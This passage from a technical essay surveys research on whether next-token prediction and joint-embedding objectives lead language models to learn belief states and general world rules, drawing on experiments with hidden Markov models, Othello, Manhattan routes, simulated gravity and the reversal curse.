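where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term rewards the model for bringing the context's vector into line with the vector of the token that followed. The second prevents collapse, because it penalises a context vector that lines up with every token. The two views are therefore a passage and its continuation. These have a subject in common, but also an author, a vocabulary and a style, so the theory predicts that the model will keep both kinds of information.

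Balestriero and LeCun tested this on photographs, each with captions by five people. They trained text encoders of the same size on the captions and measured how much the representation depended on the photograph rather than on one person's wording. On their scale, 1 means that the wording makes no difference.

| Training objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Joint embedding, views are captions by different people | 0.80 |
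| Joint embedding, views are altered copies of one caption | 0.66 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.61 |

The choice of views mattered more than the choice between joint embedding and next-token prediction. When the views were altered copies of one caption, joint embedding did only slightly better than next-token prediction, which fits the scanner example. Balestriero and LeCun use the same idea to explain how closely text models come to match image models.

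The good views in these experiments still depend on people. An encoder trained on five captions of one photograph learns to keep the scene and discard the wording. In the larger experiments, an image-captioning model wrote most of the captions, so its habits partly determined what counted as the scene. Some users also want what the wording reveals, the kind of information Claude relied on when it named Kelsey Piper as the author of an unpublished passage.

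Using JEPA on ordinary text is harder because there is no second description of the same scene, so developers hide words instead. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) explains why this goes wrong. In "She ordered a ___", the missing word could be "beer", "taxi" or "book". A predictor trained on squared error has to output one point, and the best one is the average of the three representations, which may not correspond to any sensible word. An encoder can reduce the error by giving the three words similar representations. Training therefore pushes the encoder to erase the differences between them, and taken far enough, this leads to collapse. Hidden image patches cause less trouble because the surrounding patches usually leave fewer possibilities.

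Dinh and Vo trained a text JEPA and found that the hidden words' representations were hard to predict from the start, and that the representations of new sentences shrank into a few directions only later. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with five random samples of sentences. They then compared several encoders, each trained on three million sentences and then kept fixed.

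| Encoder | Is a film review favourable? | Does one sentence follow from another? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, which predicts hidden words | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins, the best of three other joint-embedding methods on both tests | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| Text JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | About 33% |

These models were small, and other ways of preventing collapse might have helped. Balestriero and LeCun's text encoders did learn useful representations using SIGReg, with captions as views. Dinh and Vo conclude that a text objective must preserve several possible continuations, not that joint embedding is impossible for language. Their conclusion is well supported, and a next-token predictor meets this requirement automatically by giving each continuation a probability.

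Most joint-embedding language models therefore keep the token loss and add to it. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) sees the lack of JEPA-style language models as a sign that such objectives are hard to design for language. Its method trains a model to predict both the next token and the representation of one version of a text from another, such as the representation of a piece of code from its English description. According to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), the method improved significantly on ordinary fine-tuning on three benchmarks, using Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

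LLM-JEPA needs paired texts, which most of a corpus doesn't have. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) describes another method, *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026), as an attempt to remove that requirement. LLM-JEPA's gains also came from fine-tuning models already trained by next-token prediction, so they don't establish that the new loss would work as the main objective of pretraining.

*Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) compares two encoders trained on Wikipedia, one to predict hidden words and the other, with a mixed objective, to predict both hidden words and representations. Across five datasets, simple classifiers were 5.5 to 9.1 percentage points less accurate at recovering word-level information from the mixed encoder than from the other. At recovering information about meaning, their accuracy on the two encoders was within one point. The encoders scored about the same on four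 standard tasks, except that the mixed one was about three points better at recognising paraphrases.

The mixed objective discarded surface detail, as LeCun would hope, but most of these tests detected no benefit from the freed capacity. Training was short, and Boukhari expects larger differences at scale.

### When a later task needs the discarded detail

The main objection to discarding detail is that nobody knows all the future uses of a model. In the scanner example, a doctor can ignore the setting, but an engineer needs it to find out why the scanner keeps drifting. A model trained on two scans of each patient discards the setting, so it can't help the engineer.

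Researchers who favour joint embedding say much the same about their own methods. Balestriero and LeCun treat a camera's viewpoint as a nuisance because captions don't determine it, but they add that a system acting through the camera has to keep track of it. Qiu, Zhu and Chen note in *Improving Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture with Diffusion Noise* (2025) that generative models are still better at producing images and enhancing their details.

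LeCun's answer is a hierarchy of representations in which the lower levels keep details that the higher ones drop, so a planner can use whichever level suits the task. This would help, but the lowest level still has to discard something, or it would be a reconstruction model.

An omission can also do harm in his planning systems. For example, a robot using the DINO world model receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to the goal's. If the encoder gives a closed door and a slightly open door the same representation, the robot can't detect that it has failed to shut the door.

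Unpredictability is also a poor guide to importance. The telephone number at the end of a letter may be the whole reason for writing, even if nothing earlier in the letter predicts it. The dose in a prescription can be just as unpredictable and important. Training an encoder to produce predictable representations encourages it to record only that a dose appears, whereas next-token prediction encourages a model to retain the figure itself, because the text may repeat it, and retaining it would then lower the loss by several bits.

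Defenders of joint embedding can reply that every model of limited size discards something, and that it is better to choose those details deliberately than to let corpus frequencies determine them. This is reasonable when the developer knows what the model is for. For example, a hospital that wants to detect illness should pair scans of the same patient.

But more capacity can fix the reconstruction model's omission without fixing the joint-embedding model's. With room for two numbers per scan, the reconstruction model stores both readings. When a joint-embedding model is trained on pairs of scans, the objective still doesn't reward storing the setting, because the setting differs between the views. If the joint-embedding model is nonlinear, it can fill the second number with another function of the illness, such as its square, which also stays the same from one scan to the next. To recover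 the setting, a developer has to know that it is missing and change the views.

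## Whether prediction makes a model represent hidden states

Next-token training scores a model on one token at a time. A critic of goal-neutrality could conclude that the model keeps only the information it needs to predict the next token, so the choice of target acts as a very narrow goal. Researchers have tested this on artificial data, where they can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would keep.

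### Belief states

Suppose a source has a few hidden states and emits a token each time it moves from one state to another. This is a hidden Markov model, and a reader sees its tokens but not its states. The reader's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. It contains everything in the past tokens that helps predict later ones, because the past affects later tokens only through the source's current state.

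Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the standard rule for updating a belief. Write the belief as a row of probabilities η. For each token *x*, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a source in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. After the reader sees *x*, the new belief is

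η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

The numerator gives each possible new state a weight, and the division makes the weights add up to 1.

Their example is the zero-one-random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who starts at an unknown point assigns probability 1/3 to each of three states, in which the next token is a 0, a 1 or a random digit. Suppose the first token is a 1. It came either from the state that always emits a 1 (weight 1/3 × 1) or from the state that emits a random digit (weight 1/3 × 1/2). Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives the reader a probability of 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that a 0 comes next. Repeating this update for later tokens gives the beliefs in the table.

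| Tokens so far | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random next) | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance of another 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 33% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

The three beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the one after. The openings 1, 0 and 0, 1 are equally common, so a model that confused them could do no better than 50% on the token after another 0, a loss of one bit. If training made a model represent only what it needs to predict the next token, its internal representations of the three rows would be alike.

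### Beliefs inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues first trained a transformer only on the tokens from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A reader's beliefs about the current state are three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that a reader of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear function from the 64 activations in the model's last layer to the three probabilities, and its outputs reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the function on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which beliefs belonged to which input.

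This result doesn't settle the question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that on Mess3, a linear function can compute the belief from the next-token probabilities alone. A model that represented only those probabilities would therefore pass the same test.

The random-random-XOR process is a better test. It emits two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A reader of its output can reach 36 different beliefs about the hidden state, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover these beliefs from any single layer, but they could from the activations of all the layers together. They then measured how far apart the model placed each pair of beliefs. The distances between the true beliefs accounted for most of the variation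 (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), while the distances between the next-token forecasts accounted for much less (0.31). The model had kept distinctions that its next prediction didn't need, though its last layer, which only has to produce the forecast, had lost some of them.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes how a one-layer transformer computes belief states. The rule for updating beliefs takes tokens in order, but attention, which lets a transformer use information from earlier positions, processes them all at once and adds up their contributions. On Mess3, attention started from the average belief and added a correction for each earlier token. The corrections shrank by a fixed factor with each step back (0.55 in one run). The sums formed a fractal of the wrong shape, which the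 rest of the layer transformed into the right one.

Two follow-ups used data from several sources at once. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), from Shai's group, found a separate belief for each source, stored in nearly perpendicular directions. For ten independent three-state sources, separate beliefs take only 20 numbers, while a single belief over all 59,049 joint states would take 59,048. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two sources influenced each other, and a linear function still recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992.

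### Why a model keeps what it will need later

Shai and colleagues' explanation is that a model which confuses two beliefs pays for it on a later token, as in the zero-one-random process.

Training can act on this because of how a transformer computes. Later positions read from earlier ones, so an error on a later token also sends a correction back to the earlier computations. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the correction at position *i* as a sum of two parts:

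correction at *i* = (from the loss on token *i* + 1) + (from the losses on all later tokens)

In a 1,000-token document, the computation at the tenth token can affect 990 predictions, and only one of them is of the eleventh token.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested myopic training, which leaves out the second part. In one task, a model read a series of random numbers. At each position it usually had to repeat the current number, but occasionally it had to add up sin(10x) for each of the previous ten numbers x. A small transformer can do this well only by computing each sine in advance. Even when the sum came up 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the sines were never used, ordinary training taught the model to compute them. That model's scaled error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answered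 zero.

The result was weaker for language. In models the size of GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found little sign of such preparation, and suggest that the features most useful for predicting the next word mostly happen to be useful later as well. Preparation became more important in larger models, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a large effect even in tiny models trained on children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected how well the models represented grammar. The size of the effect evidently depends on the set-up, but both studies found that a model can learn things from the losses on later tokens that it doesn't learn from the loss on the next token.

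### The Othello board

The best-known evidence that models represent hidden states came before this theory. In 2023, researchers trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves and reported that they could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. The moves so far determine the board, and the board determines which moves are legal from then on, so Shai and colleagues treat the board as the belief state of the game. In later tests, Vafa and colleagues, among others, found this internal board fragile, especially when two different boards allow the same next moves.

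Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained a model on random games of up to 60 moves and compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Linear functions recovered the squares that affect legal moves better in every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The researchers then retrained the model and traced how much each source of correction had contributed to its representation of the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these contributions, where a positive number means the source helped.

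| Source of correction | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the next token | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Losses on later tokens, through this position | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Losses that don't pass through this position | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The last row exists because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If tracking a corner of the board is useful at move 40, the model learns to do it, and the same computation also runs at move 12, where it is useless. This sharing seems to have contributed more to the model's representation of squares that don't affect the next move than preparation for later moves did.

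In the experiment, the model does learn about squares that its next prediction doesn't need, which answers the narrow version of the critic's charge. But it learns them less well, so the experiment also supports a weaker version. Othello is also a favourable case, because nearly every square matters to some legal move sooner or later. Neither of the two indirect sources helps the model learn a fact that no token in the corpus depends on, such as the division between left and right in the records of the pixel game.

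Monea and colleagues argued that predicting the next token competes with preparing for later ones, because the same activations have to serve both. They gave a transformer an extra step before each prediction, so that it could make the prediction in one set of activations and store information for later in another. The loss was still next-token log loss. At every size from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the new design had a lower loss than a standard transformer, by 0.042 to 0.068. The largest version needed 18 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 47 billion. A control with the extra step but no separation lowered the loss by only 0.021 to 0.048, so the extra computation explains part of the improvement and the separation explains the rest. The information a model keeps therefore depends on its architecture as well as on the data and the loss.

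### What perfect prediction doesn't require

The work above concerns what training tends to produce. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that even perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee that the vector a model uses to predict the next token is a belief state. A belief state is a vector that is enough, on its own, to generate the rest of the text with the right probabilities.

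Their counterexample is a corpus containing only the sequences ACA and BCB, equally often. The lowest possible loss is one bit on the first token and zero on the others. An initial A or B is always followed by C, so a perfect predictor can have the same final-layer vector at the first token in both cases. At the C, the model uses attention to retrieve the first token's identity and predicts the last token correctly. It therefore reaches the lowest possible loss even though the final-layer vector at the first token does not encode whether the sequence began with A or B.

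This is compatible with the random-random-XOR result, in which the last layer had also lost some of the belief. A recurrent network carries the past forward only in its current state, so one that predicts perfectly has to keep everything relevant there. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the same is true of transformers if all the layers at a position are taken together. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the random-random-XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore finds the linear representation even though the loss doesn't require it.

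Training a model to predict several tokens at once doesn't ensure that it represents the hidden state. Hu and colleagues use four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which the first letter determines whether the next two are the same or different. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B, so a model that forecasts each position separately can give the correct probabilities for both while ignoring the first letter.

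Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a model that can look up earlier text whenever it needs it has no reason to compress the past into a state with consistent rules for updating it. They think it often learns complicated shortcuts instead, which fail on new cases.

### Objectives that do require a belief state

Hu and colleagues solve this by training a second network that reads the text backwards from the end. Given a summary of the beginning and a summary of the ending, the model has to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. They prove that if it does this perfectly, the summary of the beginning is a belief state. From that summary, one could generate the last token of the text, then the one before it, and so on back to where the beginning stops.

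Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on a puzzle with a star-shaped graph. The model reads a jumbled list of links, the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path. Only the first step is hard, because after that each point has one link onward. Ordinary next-token models learned the easy steps and guessed the arm, so with five arms they were right at most 20% of the time. The Belief State Transformer solved the puzzle at all three sizes tested. On children's stories, its original version trained about 15 times more slowly than a standard model and had a higher next-token loss, although a later version matched the standard model's loss.

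Teoh and colleagues keep a single transformer and add a small network that predicts the model's next final vector from its current one and the token that actually comes next. Their theorem has two conditions:

1. The current vector gives the correct probabilities for the next token.
2. The current vector and the next token together give the correct probabilities for the next vector.

If both conditions hold at every position, the vector is a belief state, because repeating two steps gives the probability of every possible continuation. The vector gives the probability of each next token, and the small network gives the vector that follows each of them. The ACA and BCB predictor fails the second condition. If its vectors after A and B are the same, the small network can't produce the correct vector after C in both cases.

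They compared this method, Next-Latent Prediction, with ordinary next-token training and with a method that predicts several tokens at once.

| Test | Next token only | Several tokens | Next-Latent Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns in Manhattan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid Manhattan routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
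| Average of eight language tests | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |

All three models passed the first test, and ordinary next-token training did worst on the next two. But the method that predicts several tokens, which isn't guaranteed to produce a belief state, did about as well as Next-Latent Prediction on those two. Next-Latent Prediction had a clearer lead on the arithmetic task when it predicted only one step ahead (54.8% against 39.2%), and on star graphs, where it solved nearly every puzzle.

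On ordinary language, the gain almost disappeared. The last row comes from models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, and the 0.39-point improvement wasn't consistent across the eight tests. The new objective also made next-token prediction slightly worse on the training distribution. Teoh and colleagues suggest that larger models may benefit more. These language tests may also rarely depend on a compact state, or ordinary training on varied text may already supply most of what they need. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

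### From toy processes to web text

Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens. A small transformer can get close to the lowest possible loss on these processes and has enough dimensions to represent the whole belief. The researchers expect that a full belief about natural language would need more dimensions than a model has, so a language model would have to compress it. Nobody can calculate the true belief for a web page, so the direct test is impossible there.

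Balcells and colleagues tested language models already trained on ordinary data. They gave six open models, the largest with nine billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had invented 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models had probably never seen them. The forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, a linear function recovered the belief state from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of hidden Markov models, the activations contained clearly more information about the belief state than the next-token forecast could explain.

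Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to represent a different belief, and the models' forecasts moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. This is better evidence than decoding alone, because it suggests that the models use the representation. But a belief includes the next-token forecast, so that part alone might explain the whole change. The paper leaves open whether the models use the rest for later predictions. Sequences without long-range structure gave surprisingly high scores for three of the four families, so the R² values probably overstate how well the models represent beliefs. The researchers had also chosen processes that the models could predict well.

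Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real writing. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable influenced its choice of every word. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring. It kept its value 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents. An ideal observer who knew exactly how the variable worked could identify its current value 76.2% of the time. A linear function of the new model's activations identified it 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and predicted the observer's full belief over the eight values with an R² of 0.49.

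The new model had clearly learned to track a variable that the text never mentioned. Much of its score, though, came from recognising the style of each value. A control model trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other value at random, so it couldn't have learned the ring, and it still reached 0.41 on the same documents. Only the remaining 0.08 or so reflects knowledge of how the variable moves, which is what distinguishes a belief state from a running guess based on recent words.

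A larger model would probably do better than Jerpelea's. But the planted variable also had the advantage of affecting every word of the corpus, which few hidden facts do. The identity of the murderer in a detective novel, for example, affects a few dozen words.

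## Whether accurate prediction yields general rules

A belief state describes the current state of the world. A world model also needs the rules that lead from one state to the next, and those rules should hold in cases the training data never covered. Several groups have trained models to predict sequences from worlds whose rules the researchers knew exactly, then checked whether the models had learned them.

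### The street map behind a route

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran the Manhattan experiment that Quanta Magazine reported. They represented the city as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next turn of a route from its start, destination and previous turns. They trained one model only on shortest routes and another on random walks.

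"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a navigation model has recovered the street map if it gives meaningful probability to every possible turn and none to any impossible one. Nearly meeting this condition guarantees much less. For example, suppose Connect Four is played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the board is full. A predictor that gives each column a one-in-seven chance, regardless of the board's state, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

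Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that end in different situations and checks whether the model finds the continuations possible after only one of them. The researchers also replaced some of the models' turns with other legal ones to force them off course.

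| Training routes | Predicted turn is legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors didn't explain this, because adding them to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

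Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they replaced the model's representation of one intersection with that of another, the model usually chose the correct turn for the substituted intersection.

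They trace most of the model's errors to losing track of its position, even though its map is good. The model stores thousands of intersections along overlapping directions, so on long and unusual routes, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's signal can exceed it. Adding the correct position back after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Under heavy detours, it raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%, so more than a quarter of routes still failed.

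This defence doesn't apply to the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections reliably from its activations, although it did represent the direction of the destination. A much larger model trained on nearly shortest routes reached 17.1%. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so training on them does little to teach a model where the other streets lead. The random-walk corpus was also the largest, which may account for part of the difference.

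Changing the training objective had a smaller effect than changing the training data. A model trained on random walks with Next-Latent Prediction, the method of Teoh and colleagues, encoded 94.8% of the streets tested, compared with 81.9% for ordinary next-token training. Of the original models, the one trained on shortest routes encoded 23.5% and the one trained on random walks encoded 89.2%.

### The inductive-bias probe

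A model may contain a good map and still not use it for anything new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues test this by giving a trained model a few examples of a new task. The examples leave most cases open, so the model's guesses about the rest show which situations it treats as alike. This tendency is its inductive bias. For Othello, the probe works as follows:

1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
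2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the position it leads to.
3. Record the labels that the model gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of examples and labels.

If the model bases its guesses on the board, two sequences that lead to the same position should get the same label. R-IB, for "respecting state", measures how consistently this happens. Sequences that lead to different positions should often get different labels, and D-IB, for "distinguishing state", measures this. On both measures, 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model needs to do well on both, since it could score perfectly on R-IB by giving every sequence the same label.

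| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Walker on a line of five positions, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Walker on a line of five positions, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained Othello model chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but its guesses followed the board no better than an untrained network's. Recurrent networks did better with the walker, and one kind scored 0.78 and 0.92.

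The Othello model distinguished less between different boards when they allowed the same legal next moves (D-IB of 0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). Models that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This agrees with Rofin and colleagues' finding that models represent squares more accurately when those squares affect the next move. The random-walk taxi model also represented intersections similarly when they had the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this helps, because a model that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn.

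The probe's results depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 500 instead of 100, the Othello transformer's D-IB rose to 0.85 and its R-IB fell to 0.58. The probe also measures only the model's first guesses, so it can miss other ways the model could use its knowledge. Prediction training helped a lot on new tasks about the board. For example, the pretrained transformer judged which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for an untrained one. Next-token training had evidently taught the model something useful about the board, even though the model didn't base its first guesses on that knowledge.

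### A different law of gravity for each sample

In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

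The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The method was sound, since it found Newton's law in all five samples when the answers came from a simple predictor that knew the true masses and positions.

The task was partly unfair because the positions contain almost no information about a planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is harder to move in the same proportion, so its mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system, which left only the distance to vary within each system. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and again the model's answers didn't follow Newton's law.

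More generally, a model can predict orbits without the concept of force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Force becomes useful when one law must also account for tides, falling apples and the paths of cannonballs, none of which appear in a corpus of orbits. Text describes all of them, so this experiment is a weak test of Sutskever's claim about text.

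Language models are trained on text that states Newton's law, but they may not apply it where it holds. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that fitted them weren't Newton's. The test used models from 2025 and covered only five solar systems.

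### Cases that follow from a rule

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested rules more directly. Their worlds have 1,024 states and a few actions, and taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A rule holds everywhere in a world, for example that "left" always undoes "right". They trained a model on 95% of the transitions without stating the rule. The other 5% followed from the rule and the transitions the model had seen. For instance, if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from 1 to 2.

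They trained models on the same two-step paths in two ways. In next-state training, a model predicts each state from everything before it, as in ordinary next-token prediction. In compositional training, it gets only the starting state and the actions, so it has to infer the middle state.

Transformers, recurrent networks and a state-space model all learned the transitions they saw. With next-state training, they beat chance on unseen transitions only for a trivial rule, in which two actions were identical. With compositional training, they averaged 96% on three kinds of rule: inverses, commutativity (the order of actions doesn't matter) and composition (one action equals two others in succession). They did not learn periodicity, the rule that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start, with either method.

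When a model can see the current state, an inverse world is a table with 2,048 entries, one for each combination of a state and one of the two actions. The model can reach the lowest possible loss on the entries it sees regardless of what it predicts for the remaining hundred or so, so only the network's inductive bias can determine those predictions. After next-state training, 64% of the wrong answers were the state that the other action would have produced. Hiding the middle state probably helps because the model must then represent that state in a form to which it can apply the next action.

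Detkov and Thomson made the transformer for the inverse world 17 times larger, used up to eight times as many states and doubled the training time. Performance with next-state training stayed at chance throughout. But the largest model had only ten million parameters, so the test provides little evidence about systems thousands of times larger.

They then repeated the comparison in a simulated house, where a model predicts what a camera will see after each step, and with language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the language models on facts about 512 people with invented names. One version of the facts named the middle person, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out Ines, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera".

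| Rule | Middle step shown | Middle step hidden |
|---|---|---|
| House: a step back undoes a step forward | 50% | 83% |
| House: forward then right equals right then forward | 51% | 93% |
| Language models: successor and predecessor | 1% | 45% |
| Language models: a parent's parent is a grandparent | 1% | 73% |

The 1% is an average over the two language-model tests. In the house, predicting the next view by shifting the pixels scored 41% and 44%, so next-step training added little.

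The grandparent result depends partly on wording, since "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" nearly answers the question about Dana's grandparent. When Detkov and Thomson removed every path that gave such a hint in a small world, accuracy under compositional training fell from 92% to 50%, while accuracy under next-state training stayed at zero.

The language models did not learn from any wording that the child of a person's parent might be that same person. This is probably because parents can have several children, so the rule doesn't give a unique answer. A transformer trained compositionally scored 99% on an artificial family tree where every parent had one child, but 63% when there was a 10% chance of a second child.

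### How far the consequences reach

A model can infer some missing transitions directly from those it has seen, but others only after it has worked out a different missing transition. Detkov and Thomson use "proof depth" for the number of rounds of inference needed. Suppose "forward" and "right" lead to the same state in either order. If a model has seen that forward leads from 1 to 0, right from 0 to 2 and right from 1 to 3, it can infer that forward leads from 3 to 2. That inference has depth 1. If one of those three transitions is also missing and has depth 1, the inference has depth 2.

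With two-step paths, compositional training gave 95% accuracy at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. Beyond that, accuracy was no better than chance. With four-step paths, accuracy reached 95% at depth 2 but still levelled off at about 20% for the deepest cases.

The models also almost never learned a correct answer before the answers it depended on. With four-step paths, each of the first four depths took about twice as long to learn as the one before. Training therefore does seem to spread a rule's consequences through what a model knows, but slowly and with losses at each step.

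### Facts in one direction

Language models show a similar gap with ordinary sentences. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. Given a description, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time if it had learned the fact with the description first. It almost never did so if it had learned the fact with the name first, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

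More wordings of each fact, larger models and extra examples of facts written in both orders didn't help. GPT-4 showed signs of the same problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data.

The models can apply the rule to facts in the prompt. Given "A is B", GPT-4 easily infers "B is A". A better predictor would also apply the rule to facts it had learned in training, because a text that gives a fact in one order makes the other order more likely elsewhere. But on each sentence, the loss rewards only predicting later words from earlier ones.

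Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that the gap depends on whether the training text puts a person's name before or after the description. They fine-tuned several models on invented facts and tested them with four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that had learned the facts with the name first chose correctly 65 to 78% of the time, whether the question gave the name or the description. Models that had learned the description first did about as well as chance, even though they could give the name when asked directly.

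When Lin and colleagues had the models recall a relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always started from a name. The researchers suspected that this habit came from pretraining text, so they took 101,584 sentences containing people's names from English Wikipedia. Of the valid sentences, 76.9% had a name as their subject, not counting those that began with "he" or "she". The researchers consider the link likely but couldn't test it without control over a model's pretraining.

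Two other studies suggest that changes to training can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed and names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in both orders.

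### Answers that give the next step away

In teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each token from the real text before it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that this can stop a model from learning to plan.

A more familiar complaint about next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains an error 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this complaint is about how people use the predictor, not what it learned. They argue instead that training can produce a bad predictor in the first place.

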